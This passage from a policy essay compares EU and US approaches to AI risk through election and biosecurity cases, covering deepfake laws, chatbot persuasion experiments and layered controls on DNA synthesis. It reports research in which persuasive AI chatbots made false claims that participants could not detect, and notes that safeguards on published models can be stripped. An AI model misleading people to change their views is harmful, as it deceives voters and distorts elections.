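The EU's Code of Practice does require such testing. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and "harmful manipulation". The Code defines manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It lists damage to democratic processes as a possible result. Signatories would therefore have to consider misuse such as the false messages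 about polling stations, whether or not anyone got hurt.

ARI's blueprint also requires every safety plan to cover the risk of "harmful manipulation", including large-scale influence operations, particularly those directed by foreign states. The Code places more weight on the method of manipulation, especially long conversations in which people cannot tell that a system is influencing them. The blueprint's emphasis on foreign states fits American national security law better, but many deceptive campaigns are domestic.

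Both have trouble separating manipulation from persuasion, which is routine work for parties, charities and advertisers. A test may show that a model changed the minds of 10% of the people who talked to it without showing whether it gave them good arguments or misled them. The Code focuses on deception and hidden influence, while ARI would have developers set thresholds for a model's behaviour or test results, subject to federal minimum standards. Developers would still have to decide how much influence is too much, with far less guidance than a toaster maker has on how hot a toaster can safely get.

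### One model in three settings

A hypothetical developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Over three years, its revenue has been $12 billion ($7 billion in the past year) and its spending on AI development $18 billion ($8 billion in the past year). It first uses the model in-house to write software, then sells it as a chatbot. Another company later pays for access and builds a campaign tool that sends each voter a personalised message. The table treats all the rules as if they were in force, including the FRONTIER Act and Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal.

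| Trigger | In-house | Chatbot | Campaign tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use (EU high-risk list) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, with duties on the toolmaker and the party using it |
| Model (compute thresholds) | Covered in the US; unclear in the EU | Covered | Model covered; toolmaker not covered |
| Company (size or spending) | Developer covered | Developer covered | Developer covered; toolmaker not covered |

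The list of high-risk uses does not apply while the developer uses the model in-house to write software, because writing software is not on the list. Using the model to decide which employees to promote would be high-risk, even if the developer never sold the model. The rules for general-purpose models are less clear. The AI Act's recitals exempt a developer's own model if it serves purely internal processes, is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. But under the same recitals, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act clearly require summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

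Once the developer sells the chatbot, the EU's systemic-risk duties apply in full, and the developer must publish a model report in the United States. The list of uses still does not cover the chatbot, because a general chatbot has no listed purpose, although the AI Act separately requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines. The company's status does not change, because its size is the same.

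The campaign tool is the first of these cases to be covered by the list of uses, because the toolmaker intends to influence votes and voters see the output. The toolmaker must therefore assess the risks, keep documentation and allow for human oversight. The American frontier laws do not apply to the toolmaker, because it hasn't trained a model. They still apply to the developer, but its safety plan only has to deal with catastrophic risks, which don't include misleading voters. In the EU, the developer would have to consider harmful manipulation if it had signed the Code.

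The toolmaker could avoid most of this by switching to a smaller model that a start-up trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations and published for anyone to run. That model is below both compute thresholds, and the start-up is too small for the rules on companies. Unless the Commission designated the model, only the EU's high-risk list would cover the campaign tool's risk to voters. A person who wanted help making a pathogen could also switch to a small published model, and a list of regulated uses would not stop them.

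## Elections as a test case

AI can affect an election in four ways. Someone can use it to fabricate an image or recording of a candidate. A chatbot can persuade a voter to change her mind. Networks of automated accounts can make an opinion look more popular than it is. Election offices can also use AI to help run the vote, for instance to match signatures on postal ballots. A claim under product law requires a product, a defect and an injured person. In an election, the remedy should also come before polling day if possible, because courts very rarely order a new vote.

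| | Product | Defect | Injured person | Remedy in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting software | Yes | Testers can find it | Voters and candidates | Usually |
| Fabricated image or voice | A generator with many other uses | Debatable | The person depicted | Sometimes |
| Automated accounts | Several ordinary tools | Rarely | Nobody in particular | If the platform notices |
| Lawful persuasion | A chatbot | No | Nobody | Nothing to remedy |

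### Software that runs the vote

Voting software fits product rules well because it has one purpose, a known buyer and a correct answer to test it against. The US Election Assistance Commission accredits laboratories that test voting machines against published guidelines. The guidelines are voluntary at the federal level, but many states require some form of this testing. Officials could test signature-matching software similarly by running it on signatures from known signers and counting how many genuine ones it rejects.

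Mistakes still happen, but officials can often correct them. On election night in 2020, Antrim County, Michigan, which usually votes Republican, wrongly reported a lead for Joe Biden. Staff had changed the design of some ballots late and not updated all the scanners to match. They corrected the figures within days, and a later hand count of the paper ballots confirmed that Donald Trump had won the county.

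Elections, unlike ordinary products, have to be checkable by the public. In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the voting computers used in the 2005 federal election because ordinary citizens could not check the essential steps without expert knowledge. Nobody had shown that the machines miscounted, and the court let the result stand. A voting machine can therefore pass every technical test and still be unacceptable. Paper ballots and hand counts largely solve this problem for vote counting, and electoral law can require both without special rules for AI.

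### Fabricated images and voices

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call imitating President Biden's voice and urging them not to vote. A political consultant, Steve Kramer, had commissioned it. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for falsifying the caller's number, under a rule unrelated to AI. The fine supports the argument that existing law already covers the harmful acts. But it came eight months after the primary, and in 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of the state's criminal charges. The voice software also had no obvious defect, since it imitated the voice well, as its makers intended.

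Campaigns routinely paid for fabricated images in the November 2026 midterms. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By October it had found 220, worth over $137 million, compared with about $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to China's state news agency (Xinhua, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?*, 2026). After the vote, the group estimated the total at at least $187 million. The true totals are probably higher, because AI is hard to detect and campaigns often don't admit to using it. More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026).

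The ads don't seem to have decided much. Over 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, and strategists from both parties told reporters that the ads had not been pivotal or memorable, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). One of the losers was Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, whose campaign and supporters had made several deepfakes of his opponent. But this is weak evidence, because nobody knows how Paxton would have done without the deepfakes, and many of the ads were absurd on purpose, such as one that showed Democrats in Greek armour inside a Trojan horse. Their failure to win votes is a poor guide to the effect of a realistic forgery released the night before an election.

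Even forgeries that fool no one may do harm by making voters doubt genuine recordings. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts worry about this as well as about the fakes themselves. A survey by the University of California San Diego found that 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms, though this doesn't show that deepfakes changed any votes.

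The Brennan Center, a legal institute that works on voting rights, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rejected false claims about elections, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). A regulator could reasonably call this failure to recognise fakes a defect, because a developer can measure it and try to fix it. But a voter misled by a fake would still have no injury that product liability recognises.

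### Deepfake laws in American courts

Shapanka notes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there are no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states. About 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign ads. Some ban deceptive material near an election, and others allow it with a label. Several of these laws have faced challenges under the First Amendment, which protects political speech, including much that is false, more strongly than almost any other kind.

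| State law | What it does | Position after the latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2655 | Makes platforms remove deepfakes that users report near elections | Struck down, August 2025 |
| California, AB 2839 | Bans materially deceptive election content | Permanently blocked for the plaintiffs, August 2025 |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | Restricts AI deepfakes during elections | Permanently blocked, January 2026 |
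| Minnesota | Makes spreading election deepfakes a crime | Not blocked; challenges failed on procedure |
| Vermont | Requires disclosure of fabricated content | Attorney general barred from investigating one satirist, September 2026 |
| Montana, SB 25 | Bans unlabelled deepfakes within 60 days of voting | Temporarily blocked for the plaintiffs, September 2026 |

California's AB 2839 addressed the lack of an injured person by letting anyone who saw the material sue for damages. *California’s “Deepfake” Election Ad Ban Is Unconstitutional, Federal Court Rules* (2025), a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, reports that the court found the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. Letting every viewer sue also creates a new problem, because a satirist with a million viewers could be sued by any of them.

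A judge also struck down the companion law, which put the duty on platforms. The decision relied on Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from most liability for what users post, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). In Minnesota, X Corp. made the same argument and lost because it had not shown that it faced enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law. An appeals court denied a state legislator's request to temporarily block the Minnesota law because she had waited 16 months to ask, according to Mealey's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026). Neither Minnesota ruling decided whether the law violates free speech.

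Bloomberg Government's *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court Says* (2026) reports that the judge called Hawaii's Act 191 "presumptively invalid" because it restricted political speech based on its content and speaker. The judge, a Biden appointee, ruled for the Babylon Bee, a conservative satirical site, so the ruling is hard to dismiss as partisan.

Montana's law is milder because it lets a campaign use a deepfake if the campaign clearly says that AI has significantly altered the material. The plaintiffs had sent voters mailers showing Republican candidates waving pride flags. The state official who enforces the law testified that the mailers were satire, which the law exempts. But he had also sent a warning letter, and the judge found that the threat of enforcement was real, according to Lutey's *Federal Judge Blocks Montana’s AI Campaign Ad Law* (2026). To apply the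 exemption, an official has to decide which political messages are satire. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge cited the exemption itself as part of the constitutional problem.

The Montana ruling protects only the people who sued, because the US Supreme Court has limited how far a single district judge's order can reach. Everyone else still has to obey the law. A national campaign has to follow about 30 sets of rules, some of which have not been challenged in court but would probably be struck down if they were.

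Most of the successful challenges came from satirists or makers of obvious caricatures. Courts have said much less about realistic forgeries. A law confined to false information about when, where and how to vote would have a better chance of surviving a challenge, because in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) the Supreme Court indicated that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting procedures. Such a law would cover a fake official announcing that polling stations had closed, but not a fake recording of a candidate insulting her own voters.

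### What chatbots can do in an experiment

A chatbot that changes a voter's mind with true facts and fair arguments has done nothing wrong, and neither has its maker. Experiments show that chatbots may be very good at this kind of persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and motivated people could change others' views on policy. In the main experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes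 of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still lost, by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The restriction also reduced the AI's checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation.

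The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up, and they felt as well informed by false claims as by true ones. If voters can't filter out false claims, accuracy depends on whoever trains and instructs the model. This is a reason to put duties on developers and campaigns instead of relying on voters to be careful.

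*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger study published in *Science*, found a similar problem. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Both mattered more than the size of the model or tailoring the message to the individual, so a campaign could get a very persuasive chatbot by adjusting a small published model that no compute threshold covers. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

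Experiments on support for candidates are more relevant to elections than experiments on policy opinions. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian and 2025 Polish elections. In the United States, a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one favouring Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved by around 10 points. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and the effects might not occur in a real political environment (Nature Asia, 2025).

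### From an opinion to an election result

Most of the effect wears off. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had 2,782 of their participants rate the policies again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. But a campaign could hold its conversations in the last week before an election, and the study did not measure how much of the effect remains after a few days.

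Real campaigns also face rival messages, habits and voters who aren't listening. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. During the 2020 presidential campaign, another team tested an $8.9 million programme of digital ads on two million voters and found no average effect on turnout. These experiments make large effects from AI seem less likely, but they don't rule them out because none used a chatbot that could reply to voters.

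A campaign's difficulty is getting people to talk to its chatbot for 14 minutes without being paid. Suppose a million people vote and a candidate is behind by 20,000 votes. She needs a little more than 10,000 of her opponent's voters to switch to her. If 2% of the people who talk to her chatbot switch, she needs more than 500,000 conversations. If only 1% of voters agree to talk, 200 people switch and the gap shrinks by 400 votes. That could decide a close council seat but not this election, and her opponent can use a chatbot too.

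A company that already has the audience would not face this difficulty. A survey of American voters, reported by Xinhua, found that about two in five had received election details through an AI search summary. In the same imaginary election, that would be 400,000 people. If a slanted summary switched the votes of 1% of them, the gap would change by 8,000 votes. A rival campaign could not easily answer the summary, because it might never see it. The invented figures may be much too high, but they show why Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues worry about suppliers as well as users, since a company can decide which positions its model will argue for.

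Elections therefore give some reason to supervise the developers of general-purpose models, mainly to look for bias across millions of conversations. Inspecting one conversation would seldom reveal a small bias, and even a biased answer might be accurate. American law would probably offer little help, because a company that openly favoured a candidate could claim the same freedom as a newspaper that endorses one.

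### Automated accounts and the European rules

A network of false accounts usually combines several ordinary tools, such as phone numbers, scheduling software and a text generator. Each may work as its maker intended. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. They tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, according to Ahmed. OpenAI found and stopped the operation, but some outlets had already published its stories.

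The EU's Digital Services Act regulates the platforms where the accounts operate, so regulators do not have to find a defect. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year how their services could harm elections and public debate, reduce those risks, and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Nobody has to prove that a particular post changed a vote, and platforms can look for coordinated behaviour without deciding whether the opinions are true. But the Act leaves platforms a lot of discretion to decide what counts as a risk and how much they must do about it. It also does not cover stories in a small newspaper, or a chatbot that does not count as a platform or search engine of that size.

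Paid political messages fall under a separate EU regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 2025. Each ad must carry a label with the sponsor's name and a link to details of the ad's cost and targeting. Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only if those people gave it for that purpose, and may not build profiles from sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy ads in the last three months before a vote. The regulation applies whether or not an ad is truthful. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU in response, which probably hurts new parties more than well-known ones.

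The AI Act's high-risk duties for systems intended to influence votes start in December 2027, several months after France's next presidential election. They will suit problems of accuracy better than problems of persuasion, because the maker of a campaign chatbot can test how often it invents facts, but no technical standard can determine how persuasive a truthful chatbot is allowed to be. Since August 2026, the Act has also required people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial, with a lighter duty for obvious satire. European officials, too, will have to decide what counts as satire, although free-speech law gives them more room than American officials have.

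### Romania's annulled vote

Romania offers the clearest example of a state using the strongest remedy available, annulling an election. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had declared no campaign spending, came first in the presidential election with about 23% of the vote. Most polls a few weeks earlier had put him in single digits. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president published intelligence files, and on 6 December the court annulled the whole election, after Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the run-off.

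The files described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active shortly before the vote, and a TikTok user who had paid about $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. The court cited undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of digital technology and AI. But the files mostly described coordinated posting and paid influencers, and gave little detail about any use of AI. Romanian journalists later reported that the National Liberals, a governing party, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu.

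Nobody has shown how many votes the campaign won him. He finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate. If the voters it won over would otherwise have stayed at home, the campaign would have needed to win him about 350,000 votes, or one in six of his total, to put him in the run-off. If they would all have voted for the third-placed candidate, half that number would have been enough. The files record accounts and payments, but not how many people changed their minds because of a video, and TikTok recommended his videos to many people who may have liked him anyway.

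In January 2025, the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, said that courts should annul elections only in exceptional cases, when violations may have affected the result, and should not rely solely on classified intelligence. It acknowledged that the effect of an online campaign is very hard to prove. Courts that required strict proof would therefore almost never be able to annul an election because of such a campaign, but if they accepted weak proof, the losing side could challenge any surprising result.

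The other remedies also had problems. TikTok could have removed the accounts earlier if it had recognised what the campaign was. A fine for hidden spending would have been proportionate but would have left Georgescu in the run-off. Letting the run-off go ahead might have given the presidency to someone who had broken the rules to get there. The European Commission did not open formal proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act until 17 December, eleven days after the annulment. The political advertising rules, which would have required labels on paid influencer videos, did not yet apply.

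In March 2025 the authorities barred Georgescu from the new election. Another nationalist, George Simion, won the first round in May with about 41%, nearly twice Georgescu's earlier share, and then lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan. Simion's success suggests that Georgescu's support did not come only from TikTok, though anger at the annulment may have increased Simion's vote. The annulment removed a candidate who may have benefited from an unlawful campaign, but it also discarded more than nine million votes.

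### When the overseers are candidates

Politicians who write and enforce rules on election speech might lose their jobs if some of that speech persuades voters, whereas a toaster inspector's job does not depend on which toasters sell well. This objection applies much more to elections than to other societal-scale risks, and it holds even if everyone acts in good faith.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, publicly attacked a satirical video of Kamala Harris and later signed the laws that its maker challenged. In Vermont, a content creator posted an AI video in which a Republican candidate uses an excavator to drop the Democratic incumbent into a dumpster. Five days later the state's attorney general, also a Democrat, formally demanded information from him. Townhall's *Democrat AG Targeted a Content Creator for Bashing Leftist Candidate* (2026) reports that a federal judge stopped the investigation,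 noting the video's "ridiculous nature." Townhall, a conservative outlet, concludes that the attorney general was targeting a political opponent. The judge's reported remarks don't establish this, but a creator who receives such a demand during a campaign may stay silent whatever the motive.

The Romanian case had a similar problem. Politicians choose the judges of the Constitutional Court, which annulled an election in which the prime minister had just come third. The annulment did not help his coalition in the end, because its candidate also came third in the new election.

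An independent electoral commission can keep these decisions away from candidates. The US Federal Election Commission has six seats, no more than three of which may go to one party, and it needs four votes to act. That protects each party from the other but often produces deadlock. In 2024 the commission declined to write special rules for AI and said that its existing ban on fraudulently impersonating a candidate applied regardless of the technology used. Canada has used a panel of five senior civil servants who could warn the public during a campaign if interference threatened a free and fair election. They issued no warning in 2019 or 2021. A warning doesn't remove the speech or cancel the vote, but it could hurt the candidate the interference was meant to help, even if she knew nothing about it.

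Courts are usually more independent and have to give reasons, but they are slow. A French law of 2018 is meant to speed them up. In the three months before a national election, a judge can order a platform to stop the spread of false claims and must rule within 48 hours. The claims have to be clearly false and likely to distort the vote, and someone must be spreading them deliberately, on a large scale and by artificial or automated means. In the first case, in 2019, two opposition politicians asked a court to remove a tweet by the interior minister, who had exaggerated an incident at a Paris hospital. The court refused because the tweet was not wholly invented and nobody had shown that it was spreading artificially. The same narrow test would also protect the minister's critics, but it would not cover a skilful forgery that real people chose to share.

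Disclosure rules that ignore content leave officials the least room for favouritism. An official who checks whether an ad names its sponsor doesn't need to decide whether it is fair, funny or true. Many American deepfake laws, however, require a label only if the material is deceptive, so someone has to decide that first. The lawyer for the Montana plaintiffs argued that such labels are meant to discredit the message. Research cited by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggests that a plain AI label may not do this, because labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. That makes labels easier to defend as information but less useful as protection, and foreign operatives and people running false accounts will mostly ignore them.

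For ordinary campaigns, it would be reasonable to require disclosure of who paid for a message and how they targeted it, whatever its content, and to have courts deal quickly with false information about how to vote. Neither rule needs an AI regulator. Developers could also give outside researchers enough access to check whether a chatbot treats opposing candidates differently when asked equivalent questions. This would address the risk of a biased supplier without letting a government decide what the model should say about the government's opponents. Researchers would still disagree about some results, because an accurate chatbot will describe two candidates differently if one has a better record.

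## Biosecurity as a test case

Suppose someone learns laboratory skills from a chatbot, orders synthetic DNA from a supplier and releases a pathogen. The chatbot's explanations were clear and correct, as its developer intended. The supplier shipped the exact sequence the customer ordered, and by the usual test the DNA would be defective only if it contained a mistake. The wrongdoer is a user who hid his purpose from both companies, and the people who fall ill never dealt with the user or either company.

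A court could still find the chatbot's design defective if it lacked a reasonable safeguard, such as one that competing chatbots had. But the victims would have to show that the safeguard would have made a difference, even though the attacker may also have used textbooks, videos and other chatbots. In effect, they would have to prove uplift, which is how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to do harm compared with other available means. Even if they succeeded, an epidemic could cost far more than the developer is worth. Governments and companies therefore rely on several layers of control to stop an attack or limit its effects.

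### Five layers of control

| Layer | Who enforces it | Law or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| What a model will answer | The developer | Largely voluntary in the US, though some states make large developers publish and follow a safety plan; EU law requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks |
| Tests before release | The developer, sometimes with outside or government testers | Mostly voluntary in the US; EU law requires them for the most capable models |
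| Synthesis screening | Suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA; in the US, increasingly the bodies that fund research | Voluntary in most countries; becoming a condition of US research funding |
| Laboratory rules | Governments, funders and each institution's safety staff | Law for certain listed pathogens; funding conditions for much else |
| Public health response | Health authorities and hospitals | A public duty that depends on budgets |

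Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Many also run classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations and block those that seem to concern weapons. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question, so strict refusals also hinder legitimate research. Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, recommends "managed access", in which developers or suppliers reserve some capabilities for people whose identity and purpose they have checked. But if a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

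Pre-release tests measure a model's knowledge of biology and how well its safeguards hold. They are more common for general-purpose models than for biological design tools, specialised models that propose new proteins or genetic sequences. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, evaluate these tools too, including non-commercial ones. A university group could build such a tool while staying far below the compute and revenue thresholds in the American frontier AI laws.

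Makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check what people order and who orders it, a practice called synthesis screening. They compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the sequence. Some laboratories now print DNA themselves on benchtop machines, so screening rules have begun to cover those machines too.

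In the United States, laboratories that hold listed pathogens must register with the federal government, while many other safety rules apply only to research with federal money. A White House policy on high-risk life sciences research, described in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), now adds AI to the dangers that officials should watch. Scientists disagree about the government's tighter rules on pathogen research. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has argued for stricter controls, thinks the new rules could be too permissive or too restrictive depending on how officials apply them, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Rules also only help if inspectors know that a laboratory exists. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*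 reports that unlicensed laboratories have operated in the United States until someone found them by accident.

Public health is the last layer, and the only one that also helps against natural epidemics. Vaccines, disease monitoring and spare hospital capacity work whether or not anyone identifies an attacker.

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, but a threat gets through only where the holes line up. Suppose two layers each stop 80% of attempts. If their failures are independent, only 4% of attempts get past both. If everyone who can get past one can also get past the other, 20% do. Attackers look for weak points and the more skilled ones will find several, so it would be unwise to count on the 4% figure.

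### The laboratory trial

The importance of the layers that deal with AI depends on uplift. The best direct evidence on uplift comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together represent the main steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Half the participants could use the internet but no AI. The other half could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

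The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| What the researchers had assumed beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What outside experts and forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |

The difference between 5.2% and 6.6% amounts to one person and could easily be chance. Both groups' poor results are more surprising. The researchers and the forecasters had all expected AI to more than double the success rate.

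Low success rates also made the trial less informative. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. A null result from such a trial is therefore weak evidence that AI gives no help.

The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without it, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies between AI users being about a quarter less likely to succeed and their being more than two and a half times as likely. Under the same model, the probability that AI helped at all was about 85%. The researchers devised this analysis after the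 trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI users succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. But the models often gave wrong answers on the DNA design task. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video shows what a healthy cell looks like and how to hold the equipment.

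The victims in the opening example would also struggle to prove their case in court with these figures alone. If AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.42, then out of every 142 people who succeed with it, 100 would have succeeded anyway. The chance that AI made the difference in any one case is then about 30%, and a civil claimant usually has to show more than 50%. For the chance to exceed 50%, the ratio would have to be above 2, which is within the interval but well above the central estimate. Records of an attacker's conversations with the AI might be much stronger evidence than an average, if the developer had kept them.

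Nine novices completed the core tasks in eight weeks, five of them without AI. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Some of the tasks were simpler than real research, and the participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that a novice could do so alone.

### What developers report about newer models

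OpenAI and Anthropic have published more worrying assessments of their own models. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI first treated a model as High in July 2025 and has since done the same with other leading models. It called that first decision a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice this much help.

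Anthropic has one threshold for models that help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for models that help with novel ones (CB-2). It has used stronger safeguards against the known weapons since May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that a new model would help people who have basic training to make them. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. These findings are compatible because a model could save a skilled team a great deal of time without being able to help it make a novel weapon.

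The trial by Hong and colleagues measured novices' hands-on work with models that are now several generations old, while the companies assess current models, but mostly with written questions, simulated tasks and expert opinion. Scores from such assessments had led people to expect far more uplift than the trial found. The statement about Mythos 5 also concerns well-resourced groups, which the trial did not study, and a version of the model that the public cannot use.

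Both sources involve interested parties. A developer that reports a dangerous capability attracts regulators but also advertises how powerful its model is, and it decides for itself whether it has crossed its own threshold. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Both had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The trial was registered in advance and its results were assessed blind, so it is hard to see how either funder could have influenced the outcome.

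No similar laboratory trial of 2026 models had appeared by October 2026. Even if one were under way, its results would probably come late. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, after the companies had released better models. A government that waits for trial evidence about current models will wait indefinitely. It could shorten the delay by funding ongoing trials that add new models as they are released, but for now it has to decide without knowing the size of the current risk.

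### The case for controlling the physical step

One response to this uncertainty is to screen nucleic acid synthesis, a step that matters however good the models are. In June 2026 a group of scientists, technology executives and security experts published an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory for both synthesis orders and synthesis machines. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the Nobel laureate David Baker among the signatories. The text, in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), calls the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed", but argues that AI is improving fast and that the lack of knowledge that has held attackers back may not last.

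According to the letter, people can support screening whatever their view of AI. A design harms nobody until someone turns it into physical material, whether it came from a chatbot, a textbook or a stolen notebook. The signatories also want suppliers to keep records of orders so that investigators can trace threats that screening missed. Knowing that orders can be traced also gives customers another reason not to place dangerous ones.

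ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* adds that controls on models work poorly when developers publish the models for anyone to run, as many Chinese developers do. Screening avoids this problem because a published model cannot manufacture DNA. It also puts almost no burden on AI developers, because DNA suppliers do the work. The AI executives who signed were therefore endorsing rules for another industry, which makes their signatures less impressive than they look.

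More tellingly, leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed the letter, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, one of the two think tanks that organised the letter. Jason Gammack, who runs a synthetic DNA company, explains why suppliers support screening in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means refusing a sale, and a competitor that doesn't screen may win the order. Responsible firms are therefore asking for a law partly because it would impose the same costs on their rivals. This is a respectable motive, but Mehta and Hopkins, who otherwise favour compulsory screening, warn in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) that the rules could entrench established firms.

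### Screening as a condition of federal money

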